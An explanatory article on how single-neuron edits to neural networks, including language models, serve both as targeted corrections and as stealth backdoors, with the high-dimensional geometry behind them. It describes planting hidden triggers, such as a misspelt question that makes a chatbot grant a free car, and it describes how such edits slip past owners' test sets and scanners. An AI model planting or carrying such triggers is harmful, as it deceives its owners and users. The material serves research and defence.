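# Targeted corrections and hidden triggers in high-dimensional AI models

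## What are targeted corrections and hidden triggers?

A targeted correction changes a trained AI model to fix its answers to one or a few chosen inputs, and is meant to leave its other answers unchanged. A hidden trigger is an input, or part of one, that makes a tampered model give an answer the attacker chose, while the model behaves normally on everything else. Rewriting a single neuron, one of the many thousands of small computing units in a neural network, can produce either one. This technique relies on a geometric property of spaces with very many dimensions, and it works on both image classifiers and large language models.

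*Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the benign use. The researchers asked GPT-J, an openly available language model, to complete the sentence "The language of X-Faktor was". X-Faktor is a Hungarian television talent show, so the correct answer was "Hungarian", but GPT-J wrote "created by the team of the same name". The researchers replaced one neuron partway through the model, without retraining it, and the edited model then wrote "Hungarian, but the music was in English". The edit accounts for the word "Hungarian"; the model added the remark about the music, which may or may not be true.

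The same paper describes how an attacker could use such an edit. In its example, a company's customer service chatbot answers no to the question "Can I have a free car please?" An attacker with access to the model's weights rewrites one neuron so that the chatbot says yes. The company might well test the plain question, so the attacker leaves that answer unchanged and ties the edit to a version with odd typing errors, or to the question preceded by an irrelevant sentence about a giant tortoise. This example is hypothetical, but the researchers planted hundreds of triggers of both kinds in three language models.

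### Layers, neurons and feature vectors

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes on a new one. The list that represents an input at a given layer is called the input's feature vector at that layer. A list of two numbers marks a point on a plane, and a list of three marks a point in a room. Likewise, a list of 4,096 numbers marks a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where distances and angles follow the same formulas. The space that contains a layer's feature vectors is called its representation space, and the number of coordinates is called its ambient dimension.

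A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token, appends it to the text and repeats. Each token has its own feature vector at every layer. For the edits discussed here, the vector at the last token of the prompt matters most, because the model uses it to predict the first token of its answer.

A neuron reads a feature vector x with coordinates x₁ to xₙ. It multiplies each coordinate by a number of its own, the weight for that coordinate, adds up the products and subtracts a threshold b. It then applies an activation function to the result. The simplest common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

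output = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ − b), where ReLU(s) = max(s, 0)

A second set of weights then determines what the neuron adds to the layer's result. If the neuron's output is zero, it adds nothing. Training sets all these weights, and they make up most of a model file.

The weighted sum and its threshold form a linear separator, which divides the representation space into a side where the neuron produces an output and a side where its output is zero. For example, suppose the feature vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the neuron has the same two numbers as weights and a threshold of 0.9. The weighted sum is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the output is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. An input at (1, 0) gives a sum of 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the output is zero. But an input at (0.8, 0.6) gives 0.96, so the neuron responds to it by mistake. Such false alarms are common on a plane with many points but can become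 extremely rare in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which is the subject of the separation theorems.

A detector neuron is a neuron whose weights linearly separate one chosen feature vector from others. Its incoming weights determine when an edit acts, and its outgoing weights determine what the edit does. In the X-Faktor example, the incoming weights pick out the feature vector of one unfinished sentence, and the outgoing weights push the model towards "Hungarian". The neuron contributes almost nothing for nearly every other prompt. Its contribution is not exactly zero in many language models because their activation functions are smoother than ReLU and output small nonzero values for strongly negative sums.

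### Corrections, backdoors and stealth attacks

Model editing means changing a trained model's behaviour by altering or adding a few weights instead of retraining it. This appeals to a model's owner because retraining a large model is expensive and, as Sutton and colleagues point out, may fail to remove the error and may add new ones. A targeted correction is the most conservative form of model editing, and its quality depends on its selectivity, meaning how rarely unintended inputs activate it.

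A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger known to the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use, because a common one would disrupt the model's ordinary work and arouse suspicion. A trigger can be a word or a patch of pixels that can appear in many different inputs, or it can be one complete input, such as the misspelt question about the car.

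A stealth attack is one way to plant a backdoor. The attacker makes a small change to the model's own weights that alters its answer to a trigger and leaves its answers on the owner's secret test set unchanged. Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, turn this into a precise problem with two parties. The owner keeps a secret list of inputs, V, together with the outputs of the untouched model, and checks from time to time that the model still reproduces them. The attacker can modify the model but does not know V, apart from an upper limit on its size. Write F for the original model, Fₐ for the modified one and u′ for the trigger. The attack succeeds if

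|F(u) − Fₐ(u)| ≤ ε for every input u in V, and

|F(u′) − Fₐ(u′)| ≥ Δ.

Here ε is the largest change the attacker tolerates on the test set, and Δ is the smallest change the attacker needs on the trigger. In practice, Δ must be large enough to change the model's answer. With a ReLU neuron, ε can be exactly zero, because an inactive neuron adds nothing to the output.

The definition does not depend on which answer is right. If the original model was wrong about u′ and the modified one is right, the same two conditions describe a successful targeted correction, checked on whatever test inputs the owner has. The mathematics is the same for the correction and the attack, which differ in who made the change, whether the owner knows of it, and whether the new answer is right.

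### Changing the input, the training data or the model

Two older kinds of attack can have similar effects. One is the adversarial example, which alters the input and leaves the model as it is. For instance, small changes to a stop sign can make an image classifier label it as a speed limit sign. The attacker exploits a weakness the model already has, so verifying every weight in the file does not protect the owner. The attacker often needs only black-box access, the ability to submit inputs and see the results. White-box access, the ability to read all the weights, makes a harmful input easier to find.

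Data poisoning alters the training data. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) describe the usual way to poison a classifier. An adversary who controls a fraction of the training samples adds a pattern to them and relabels them with a target class. The trained model classifies clean inputs correctly but assigns anything that carries the pattern to the target class. Seddik and Seddik cite a 2025 experiment in which Souly and colleagues found that a larger training set did not dilute the poison, since language models of very different sizes required a nearly constant number of malicious documents.

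A stealth attack alters the model after training has ended. The attacker needs neither the training data nor any retraining, but must be able to write to the weights, which is stronger access than the other two attacks require. Tyukin and colleagues note that a poisoning attack counts as successful if the model's test performance stays within a margin the owner would accept, whereas a stealth attack can leave every output on the secret test set unchanged. Searching the training data for suspicious samples can expose poisoning, but it can't expose a stealth attack, because a stealth attack adds no samples.

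The official vocabulary does not exactly match this division. Vassilev and colleagues use "model poisoning" for attacks that work through control of a model's parameters, including cases where a third party offers a maliciously built model. However, their glossary defines poisoning in general as interference during training. A stealth attack therefore fits their description of model poisoning but fits their general definition of poisoning only loosely.

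### Who can alter a model, and what a user can check

A model's developers and others inside the organisation can change its weights, but someone who uses the model only through a website or a programming interface normally cannot. Tyukin and colleagues mention a disgruntled or corrupt member of the development team, a person in an IT role where the system runs, and an outside company that trains the model under contract. Sutton and colleagues add malware, and note that the attack takes only a few runs of the model and that a laptop is often sufficient, so a lack of computing power will stop few people who already have access.

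Many more people can alter an open model, because its developers publish the weights and anyone may change a copy and share it again. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lazare, veni foras* that the copy people run is often not the original release. It may be a quantised version, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, a fine-tuned version with extra training for some task, or a merger of several models. Whoever made that version had the chance to make other changes to it. In a public demonstration in 2023, the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J so that it stated a chosen falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, the best-known public repository for AI models. The edited model kept its normal scores on standard benchmarks. Mithril's editing method did not use a single detector neuron, but a model edited with one would reach users in the same way.

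Files could also change in the repository itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion into part of its production systems by an autonomous AI agent system. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, so the incident is not an example of a stealth attack. But it shows that outsiders can get into the systems of a major distributor.

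A user who downloads a model has several checks available, and each covers only part of the problem:

- A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. If it matches the one the publisher announced, nobody has changed the file since publication. It cannot reveal an edit that an insider made earlier.
- If the model is a modified copy, the user can compare its weights with those of the declared original. Fine-tuning and quantisation change weights broadly, as Zeng and colleagues explain, while their own backdoor changes a few neurons a great deal. The comparison requires an original that the user has reason to trust.
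- The user can put test questions to the model. This catches general damage, but a stealth attack is by definition a change that the owner's test set does not reveal.
- An automated scan can look for unusual neurons without any original for comparison. A detector that Zeng and colleagues had an AI agent build flagged 91.4% of edited test models, and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones.

Those last figures make the detector more suitable for a first screening than for deciding whether a model has been edited. If one of a thousand models on a repository carried such an edit, scanning them all would probably catch it but would also wrongly flag about 97 clean models. The detector's success with one editing method is also weak evidence that it would work on others. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the surrounding application to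 limit the harm its outputs can do.

### Two lines of work with one geometry

Targeted corrections came before hidden triggers. In *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016) proposed a way to repair AI systems already in use, whose owners might lack the computing power, time or original data to retrain them. They added a small corrector to the system. In the simplest case, this is a single neuron that takes the system's internal feature vectors as input and overrides its output when it detects a known mistake. They tested the method on a network that detects pedestrians, using feature vectors of 4,096 numbers. One neuron removed more than ten false alarms in a street video without removing any correct detections. The corrector was attached to the end of the system and did not change the network's weights.

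Two of the same mathematicians, Alexander Gorban and Ivan Tyukin, later helped to work out the malicious counterpart. *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Tyukin, Higham and Gorban, 2020) named stealth attacks and showed that, in a space with enough dimensions, changing one neuron can suffice even if the attacker has never seen the owner's test data. Gu and colleagues had already introduced backdoors in 2017, using poisoned training data, but the 2020 paper added the link to the geometry of correction. The 2024 work on language models then treated corrections and attacks together, and by November 2026 researchers at Microsoft had planted backdoors in AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, by editing fewer than ten neurons. According to Zeng and colleagues, an AI coding agent had discovered the core idea on its own.

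Sutton and colleagues conclude that a model which is easier to edit is also easier to attack. That holds for the edits they studied, which act on one exact prompt, but owners and attackers need different things from an edit. An owner usually needs a correction that generalises to rewordings and consequences, so that someone who asks in other words what language X-Faktor is in also gets the right answer. A model in service also makes many mistakes, and its owner can't choose which inputs cause them. An attacker can choose the trigger freely, may need only one, and benefits if no rewording activates the edit. However, the attacker has to get write access and keep the edit from being found on inspection, while the owner can work openly. Both can use the same detector neuron, but do both benefit equally as the number of dimensions grows?

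## Why is one point so easy to separate in high dimensions?

A detector neuron is selective only if its linear separator divides one feature vector from all the others. In a crowd of points on a plane, this is impossible for most points, because a point in the middle has neighbours in every direction and any straight line that cuts it off also cuts off some of them. But among a million random points in 100 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost certainly separate any one point from all the rest. The neuron needs no training, because the point's own coordinates can serve as its weights.

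### Concentration of measure

Inside a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, a smaller ball with the same centre and radius r takes up a fraction r^d of the volume. In three dimensions, a ball of radius 0.95 takes up 86% of the volume, which leaves 14% for the outer shell. In 100 dimensions it takes up only 0.6%, so a random point in the larger ball almost certainly lies within 0.05 of the surface.

Random points also extend very little in any one direction. Gorban and Tyukin (2017) showed in *Stochastic Separation Theorems* that a random point reaches further than r in a given direction with probability at most ½(1 − r²)^(d/2). For r = 0.5 and d = 100, this is less than 3 in ten million, whereas the probability in three dimensions is 16%. A point can be far from the centre but extend only a little in any given direction, because many coordinates each contribute a small part of that distance.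 Seen from the centre, two random points lie almost at right angles to each other.

Both effects are examples of concentration of measure. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines this generally using the concentration function, which is the largest share of the total probability that can lie farther than a distance ε from a region holding at least half of it. On a high-dimensional sphere, this share falls exponentially as ε grows, so nearly all of the surface lies close to any region that covers half of it. Nearly all of the surface is therefore close to both the northern and southern hemispheres, which means it is close to the equator. The same is true for any other equator.

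In *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*, Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2020) trace these ideas to the physics of gases, in which Maxwell, Boltzmann and Gibbs studied systems with enormous numbers of particles. The mathematician Paul Lévy later proved the first general concentration theorem. Concentration often causes problems in data analysis. For instance, distances between random points become nearly equal, so methods that look for a point's nearest neighbours stop working well. Researchers call such problems the "curse of dimensionality" and the helpful effects, such as easy separation, the "blessing of dimensionality".

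### Separating one random point from another

Let y be the feature vector to detect and x some other feature vector, and pick both uniformly at random from the unit ball. Write ⟨x, y⟩ for the inner product x₁y₁ + … + x_d y_d, which is the weighted sum that a neuron with weights y computes for the input x. Write |x| for the length of x, so that ⟨x, x⟩ = |x|². Now give the neuron the threshold ⟨y, y⟩. Its boundary is the flat surface that passes through y at right angles to the line from the centre to y. The neuron separates y from x if

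⟨x, y⟩ < ⟨y, y⟩.

The test fails if ⟨x − y, y⟩ is zero or more. Completing the square gives

⟨x − y, y⟩ = ¼|x|² − |y − ½x|²,

so failure means that y lies within a distance ½|x| of the point ½x. In other words, y lies in the ball whose diameter runs from the centre to x. On a plane, this is the schoolbook theorem that the angle in a semicircle is a right angle.

The radius of this excluded ball is at most ½, and halving a radius has a drastic effect in high dimensions. It divides the area of a disc by 4, but it divides the volume of a 100-dimensional ball by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. For a given x, the excluded ball takes up a fraction (|x|/2)^d of the unit ball, and this is the probability that y falls into it. To average over x, note that |x| is at most t with probability t^d, so its density is d·t^(d−1). Then

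P(failure) = ∫₀¹ (t/2)^d · d·t^(d−1) dt = (d/2^d) · 1/(2d) = 2^−(d+1).

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove this formula as part of a more general theorem in *Relative intrinsic dimensionality is intrinsic to learning*. The formula is easy to check in one dimension, where the "ball" is the segment from −1 to 1 and the test fails if y lies between 0 and x. The two points are on the same side of 0 half the time, and y is closer to 0 in half of those cases, so the test fails with probability ¼, or 2^−2.

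A working detector needs a threshold slightly below ⟨y, y⟩, because at exactly ⟨y, y⟩ a ReLU neuron would output zero for y itself. If the threshold is α⟨y, y⟩, with α a little below 1, the excluded ball reaches from the centre to x/α, and the probability of failure is at most (2α)^−d. This bound still shrinks exponentially with d as long as α is above ½. A lower α gives a stronger response to y but a higher rate of false alarms.

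### One point against a million others

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. The probability that the detector for y responds to at least one of N other points is therefore at most N times the bound for a single point, or N · 2^−(d+1). For a million other points, the numbers are as follows.

| Dimension d | Probability of failure for one other point | Upper bound for a million others |
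|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0005 | 488 (useless, since no probability exceeds 1) |
| 20 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.48 |
| 30 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0005 |
| 50 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻³¹ | 4 × 10⁻²⁵ |

In ten dimensions, the detector would respond to an average of 488 of the million points, taken over all positions of y. Every ten added dimensions divide that number by about a thousand. Each added dimension therefore doubles the number of points that y can be separated from at the same risk. Keeping the risk below one in a thousand takes 29 dimensions for a million points and 39 for a billion. With α = 0.8 instead of 1, the bound for a million points in 100 dimensions rises to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is still negligible.

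A stronger requirement is that every point in a set be separable from all the others, so that an edit could target any of them. A set of a million points contains about 10¹² ordered pairs. On average, about 466 of those pairs would fail in 30 dimensions, compared with 0.0004 in 50 dimensions. In their first estimate, from 2017, Gorban and Tyukin showed that 2.7 million random points in a 100-dimensional ball are all separable with a probability above 99%. *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin, 2020) raised the number to 1.6 × 10¹⁴. *Linear and Fisher Separability of Random Points in the d-dimensional Spherical Layer* (Sidorov and Zolotykh, 2020) refined the estimates for points in a shell between two spheres. The geometry is the same in all three papers, so the higher figures come from more careful calculation.

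In simulations, the share of separable points could also be much higher than Gorban and Tyukin's early formulas guaranteed. They drew samples of 20,000 random points from cubes of up to 5,000 dimensions and tested 4,000 points in each sample against all the rest.

Bárány and Füredi proved in the 1980s that random points drawn uniformly from a ball are separable in high dimensions, and Donoho and Tanner proved a similar result for normally distributed points in 2009. These results show that a linear separator exists, but finding it can take a lot of computation. Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018), in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, emphasise that the simple rule with weights y is enough. This rule becomes a version of Fisher's linear discriminant, a classification method from 1936, if we first move the data's average to the origin, remove nearly redundant coordinates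 and rescale the rest so that the data spread equally in all directions.

### The general theorems and their conditions

Real feature vectors do not fill a ball uniformly. The stochastic separation theorems extend the result to many other distributions, and a version by Gorban and colleagues from the 2018 paper shows how. Choose y at random from the unit ball, not necessarily uniformly, but with a density that nowhere exceeds C/r^d times the uniform density. Here C is a constant and r is a number between 1/(2α) and 1. Place N other points anywhere in the ball. Then

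P(failure) ≤ N · C / (2rα)^d.

The proof is nearly the same as before. Each of the N points has an excluded ball that takes up at most a fraction (2α)^−d of the volume. Because the density is bounded, each ball has probability at most C/(2rα)^d, so by the union bound the N balls together have probability at most NC/(2rα)^d.

The theorem allows the data to be very uneven. For example, with α = 0.8, r = 0.9 and C = 1 in 100 dimensions, the density can be nearly 38,000 times the uniform density in some places, and y is still separable from almost 7 × 10¹³ other points with 99% probability. With r = 0.75, the density can reach 3 × 10¹² times the uniform density, but the guaranteed number of other points falls to about 828,000. In 50 dimensions with the same settings, that number is only 91.

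The theorem makes no assumption about how the N other points arose. They can depend on one another or come from different sources, and someone who wants the separation to fail could even have chosen them, provided they did so before y was drawn. This matters because machine learning theory usually assumes that all data points are independent draws from a single distribution, which is rarely true of the data in a deployed system. The theorem does require y to be random enough that no small region is likely to contain it.

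Gorban and colleagues call the broadest form of this restriction "smeared absolute continuity". Ordinary absolute continuity means that a region with zero volume has zero probability. The smeared version extends this to very small volumes. If a convex region's share of the ball's volume is exponentially small in d, the probability of a point landing there must also be exponentially small, wherever the other points are. Under this condition, a linear separator exists for every point in a set whose size can grow exponentially with d. However, the proof allows the set to grow by at most 5% per added dimension, compared with about 41% for the uniform ball, and the theorem does not provide the separator's weights.

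It must also be rare for points to lie very far from the centre. The excluded ball reaches from the centre to x, so a distant x excludes a large region. Grechuk and colleagues give an example with independent coordinates in which large values are more common than in a normal distribution, because their probability falls only exponentially. In this example, the number of points that can all be separated grows no faster than roughly the exponential of √d. Going from 100 to 400 dimensions doubles the exponent, but quadruples it for points distributed uniformly in a ball.

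Even when all the conditions hold, these guarantees are probabilistic, so y can still fall into an excluded ball. *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds* (2026) describes this as a trade in which many problems become much simpler in high dimensions if one accepts bounds that hold with high probability instead of always.

### How tight clusters break the result

Suppose that feature vectors with 4,096 coordinates form 1,000 equally large clusters. Each cluster is a ball of radius 0.001, and the cluster centres are random points in the unit ball. Let y belong to one of the clusters. The detector for y does not respond to the other 999 clusters, because they lie almost at right angles to y. But a point x in the same cluster differs from y only by a tiny step in a random direction. If the step leads outwards, across the boundary through y, the detector responds to x as well. Outward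 steps are almost as likely as inward ones, so the detector fails to separate y from nearly half of its cluster.

Among a million other points, about 1,000 share a cluster with y, and nearly 500 of those set off the detector. About as many would set it off if the points were spread uniformly through a ten-dimensional ball, although these vectors have 4,096 coordinates. Lowering the threshold by only 1% moves the boundary inwards by much more than the width of a cluster, so all 1,000 set it off. The example violates the density condition because the clusters contain all of the probability but almost none of the volume.

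A different separator can sometimes still isolate y. If the points of a cluster scatter in many directions, one can measure from the cluster's own centre instead of the centre of the whole data set. Gorban and colleagues analysed this in their 2018 paper by taking arbitrary points, however clustered, and moving each to a random position within a distance ε. Grechuk and colleagues calculated what the resulting theorem guarantees for 100,000 points when each point's original position is the centre for its separator. The less each point varies independently, the more dimensions are needed. With ε = 0.5, all the points are separable with a probability of at least 99.98% in 1,000 dimensions. With ε = 0.2, the guarantee is 95% in 5,000 dimensions, and with ε = 0.1 it takes 20,000 dimensions to reach 96%.

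No choice of centre helps if the points of a cluster lie along a short line. If one point is halfway between two others, any weighted sum of its coordinates is the average of the same weighted sum for the other two, so it can't exceed both. Any linear separator that responds to the middle point therefore also responds to at least one of the other two, however many dimensions the space has. Two inputs with identical feature vectors can't be separated either, because every separator gives them the same value.

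In *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning*, Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues (2021) developed theorems for separating whole clusters, because they consider clustered data especially important in practice. These theorems are useful when a correction has to cover many similar inputs. Training can itself produce clusters, because it often pulls the feature vectors of similar inputs together and pushes those of dissimilar inputs apart.

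### Intrinsic dimension

The cluster example shows that the number of coordinates can be a poor guide to separability. A better guide is how often the test fails for pairs of points from the actual data. The measure that Sutton and colleagues used for language models in 2024 turns this failure rate into a dimension. For a distribution D and a number δ,

n(D, δ) = −1 − log₂ P(⟨x − y, y⟩ ≥ δ),

where x and y are two independent random points from D. With δ = 0, the probability on the right is the failure rate of the simple test. For a uniform ball in d dimensions it equals 2^−(d+1), so n(D, 0) = −1 + (d + 1) = d, as it should. A data set thus has an intrinsic dimension of 20 if its pairs fail as often as pairs in a 20-dimensional ball. The thousand tight clusters have an intrinsic dimension of about 10, since the failure rate is close to 1 in 2,000.

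The number δ sets a safety margin. With a negative δ, a pair fails even when x falls slightly short of the boundary, so stricter margins give a lower intrinsic dimension. If all points coincide, every pair fails at any negative δ, and the intrinsic dimension is −1, its lowest possible value. A negative δ is needed to get a useful number when all feature vectors have the same length, as they roughly do after the normalisation step in many language models. At δ = 0, points on a sphere fail the test only if they coincide, because a flat surface that touches a sphere at y meets it nowhere else. The intrinsic dimension is then infinite, even for points on an ordinary circle.

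The simplest reason intrinsic dimension can be far below the ambient dimension is redundancy. If 1,000 coordinates are all multiples of a single quantity, the data lie on a line. When that quantity is spread evenly around zero, pairs fail a quarter of the time, which gives an intrinsic dimension of 1. Real data often have milder redundancy. Gorban and colleagues (2018) examined 13,233 face photographs, each of which a neural network had turned into 128 numbers. At most 63 independent combinations of those numbers accounted for practically all the variation.

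The shape of the cloud also affects its intrinsic dimension, even without redundant coordinates. For a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions, Grechuk and colleagues' formula gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which corresponds to an intrinsic dimension of about 53. Unlike a ball, a normal distribution has no outer edge, so x more often lies far enough in the direction of y to set off the detector.

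The position of the origin has an even larger effect. If the centre of a 100-dimensional ball lies 100 radii from the origin, the points look like one tight cluster from there. About half of all pairs then fail the separation test, and the intrinsic dimension drops from 100 to nearly 0. Subtracting the average from every vector restores the original value. The original definition, in Sutton and colleagues' 2023 paper, therefore always refers to a chosen centre.

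Adding coordinates doesn't necessarily help either. In the same paper, the researchers tested this with polynomial feature maps, which extend a vector with products of its own coordinates. Products of up to five coordinates turn a vector of 10 numbers into one of 3,003. As the researchers allowed longer products, the number of coordinates kept growing, but the intrinsic dimension rose and then fell. Sutton and colleagues likewise found in 2024 that the intrinsic dimension of language models' feature vectors is typically much lower than the number of coordinates.

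The union bound works for any distribution if n(D, 0) replaces d. A detector for a random y responds to at least one of N other random points with probability at most N · 2^−(n+1). For a million other points and an intrinsic dimension of 30, the bound is 0.0005, the same as for a 30-dimensional ball, whether the vectors have 100 coordinates or 4,096. This probability is an average over all possible targets, and individual targets can differ greatly. If half of a data set forms one tight cluster and the other half is spread widely, about one pair in eight fails and the intrinsic dimension is about 2. A detector for a point in the cluster responds to many others, while a detector for one of the scattered points may respond to none.

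## How does this geometry make corrections cheap?

A point's own coordinates can serve as the weights that isolate it, so a model's owner can correct an error with little data and computation. The owner adds a small unit that acts on the feature vector behind the error and leaves everything else unchanged.

### The corrector

In their 2021 paper, Gorban and colleagues describe a corrector as a device with two parts. The first is a classifier that uses the system's inputs, internal signals and outputs to separate known errors from normal operation. The second supplies a replacement answer when the classifier flags an error. The original system keeps running unchanged, so the owner can undo a correction by disconnecting the corrector.

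Retraining can't be undone this way, and it is also expensive and can introduce new errors. However, human inspectors, other AI systems or feedback from the outside world must label errors before a corrector can fix them.

The original 2016 proposal by Gorban and colleagues required a corrector to consist of parts the system could itself use, need little computation to run, generalise to similar errors, learn in a single step, and leave existing skills intact. A neuron meets the first three requirements because it is a standard part that needs little computation and can respond to similar inputs. The separation theorems address the last two. In high dimensions, one calculation gives the neuron's weights, and the neuron will probably not respond to the system's correct answers.

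### The pedestrian experiments

The researchers tested this on VGG-11, an image classifier they trained on 114,000 pictures of pedestrians and 375,000 other pictures. To search a video, the system cut each frame into overlapping crops and classified each one. Whenever the network detected a pedestrian, the corrector took in the 4,096-number feature vector from a layer near the end of the network. If the corrector's single neuron responded, the system cancelled the detection. This design can remove false alarms but can't recover a pedestrian the network has missed.

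The simplest corrector used the false alarm's own feature vector as its weights, after subtracting the average of the data. In 25 trials, each with one false alarm, it also cancelled an average of 2.1% of the 114,000 correct detections, or about 2,400 pedestrians. The feature vectors varied far more in some directions than in others, so they did not resemble a uniform ball. All 25 correctors built with Fisher's discriminant, which evens out the spread first, removed their false alarm without cancelling any correct detection, even after the researchers had reduced the vectors to the 50 combinations of coordinates that varied most.

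They then tested whether one neuron could remove 25 false alarms together. With 50 combinations of coordinates it could not do so cleanly, but with more than 87 it removed all 25 and kept all 114,000 pedestrians. The boundary has to move closer to the centre of the data to include 25 points, so it cuts off a larger region. Extra dimensions compensate by reducing the share of the data in that region.

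The tests on new videos gave mixed results. In 435 frames from the streets of Nottingham, the network correctly detected pedestrians 2,896 times and raised 189 false alarms. The researchers built single neurons from varying numbers of these false alarms and applied them to the same video. The most false alarms a neuron removed without losing any correct detections was 13. Its weights came from a support vector machine, an iterative method for finding linear separators. Neurons built with Fisher's discriminant, which needs no iteration, often removed many more false alarms than they were built from. With both methods, neurons that removed more false alarms also lost more correct detections.

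In a second video, one neuron removed all 31 false alarms and lost one of 490 correct detections. In a third, it removed 9 false alarms but lost 118 of 4,288 correct detections, which is a bad trade for a system meant to notice pedestrians. The paper describes the mistakes that one neuron fixed in the Nottingham video as independent. However, successive frames can show the same object, and repeated false alarms caused by one object would be easier to remove together.

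Gorban and colleagues proposed adding a second neuron, at right angles to the first, to reduce such losses. In n dimensions, it can almost always restore up to n − 1 correct detections that the first neuron wrongly flagged. They proved this for random points but did not test it on the videos.

### Storing corrections inside a language model

A language model already contains a suitable place for correctors, the neurons of its feed-forward layers. In this setting, researchers call a neuron's incoming weights its key and its outgoing weights its value. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, add one new neuron to the last feed-forward layer for each mistake, where a mistake is one wrong classification or one wrong token. For a feature vector q, the layer then computes

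new output = old output + a·v, where a = Act(⟨q, k⟩ + b).

Here k is the key, v the value, b an adjustable offset and Act the activation function. The key starts as the simple separator from the theorems, which is the feature vector of the input the model got wrong, rescaled so that its weighted sum for that input is 1. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, then adjusts k, b and v while the rest of the model stays fixed. The last layer is a good place for the correction because no later layer can cancel it.

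The training also penalises the new neuron for responding to any of 40,000 stored feature vectors from other inputs. In runs of about 140 corrections to a small question-answering model, the edited model kept 99% of its corrections and 99.6% of its original test accuracy with this penalty, but only 21% and 15% without it. High dimension makes selective weights easy to find, but training a neuron only to fix its own mistake may not find them.

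In a longer run, Huang and colleagues made 2,308 corrections one after another. The model kept 97% of the corrections and 95% of its test accuracy, and its size grew by 4.5%. In the shorter runs, each correction to this model took about 19 seconds on one graphics processor.

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduces GRACE, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and attaches a codebook to one layer. Each entry holds a key (the feature vector of a past mistake), a value and a radius. For each new feature vector, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the vector lies within that key's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the stored value. Otherwise, the layer works as before. When a new correction is close to an old one, GRACE widens the old radius if both need the same answer. If they need different answers, it adds a new entry and sets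 both radii to half the distance between the keys.

In one test, 1,000 corrections to a 60-million-parameter question-answering model required only 137 keys. The edited model scored 0.96 out of 1 on the corrected questions, while its score on its original test questions fell from 0.72 to 0.69. The codebook contained 0.35% as many numbers as the model. An edit to a 1.5-billion-parameter model took about 0.13 seconds. By comparison, Hartvigsen and colleagues put the cost of training LLaMA, a much larger language model, at more than $2.4 million.

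An owner can inspect the codebook and delete entries. *TANSAR* (2026) notes that deleting an entry restores the layer's unedited behaviour for that key. However, searching the codebook made one tested model about a third slower, and GRACE requires changes to the program that runs the model.

### Correcting one prompt with one neuron

The method of Sutton and colleagues needs no such changes, because it writes the key and the value into an existing neuron. After the normalisation step found in most language models and a fixed rescaling, all feature vectors lie on a sphere of radius 1. Let y be the feature vector of the prompt to correct, taken at its last token, and let x be that of any other prompt. The detector neuron computes

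s = g(⟨x, y⟩ − (1 − θ))

and passes s to the activation function. The number θ sets how far x may differ from y, and the gain g amplifies the result. The experiments used θ = 0.005 and g = 10,000. For the prompt itself, ⟨x, y⟩ = 1 and s = 50. For a vector at right angles to y, s = −9,950, which the activation function turns into practically zero.

The neuron responds positively only to vectors within about 5.7 degrees of y. Because all the vectors have length 1, |x − y|² = 2 − 2⟨x, y⟩, so this means x is within a distance √(2θ) = 0.1 of y. A linear separator on a sphere therefore selects inputs in the same way as a GRACE key with a fixed radius.

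To make room for the detector, the researchers overwrite the layer's neuron with the smallest incoming weights, because that neuron probably contributes little. Some models, including the Llama family, have neurons without an adjustable threshold. For these models, they found a direction along which nearly all feature vectors extend by about the same amount. Adding a multiple of that direction to the neuron's weights shifts nearly every weighted sum by about the same number, which acts as a threshold.

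The neuron also needs an output vector (its outgoing weights) that leads the model to the right answer. The researchers find this vector by gradient descent, which raises the model's scores for the corrected answer's tokens and keeps the vector from growing too large. In GPT-J, this search adjusts 4,096 numbers and leaves the model's about six billion parameters fixed. If the search fails, no edit is possible at that layer, even if the detector works well.

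### Many corrections in a jet-pack block

Overwriting one neuron per error would eventually damage the model. For larger numbers of corrections, Sutton and colleagues insert an extra block, which they call a jet-pack:

J(x) = x + W₂ ReLU(W₁ρ(x) + b), where ρ(x) = (x − μ)/|x − μ|.

Each correction has its own detector in one row of W₁, a threshold in b and an output vector in one column of W₂. If no detector responds, the ReLU gives exactly zero and the block passes x on unchanged. Deleting a correction's row, threshold and column removes it and leaves the others in place. Undoing an edit to an existing neuron requires a saved copy of the old weights.

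The vector μ is the average feature vector of ordinary text, estimated from 500 Wikipedia samples. Subtracting it moves the origin to the centre of the data, which raises the intrinsic dimension. At one layer of GPT-J, the intrinsic dimension was 16.7 with this step, compared with 13.9 in the feature space that GRACE uses.

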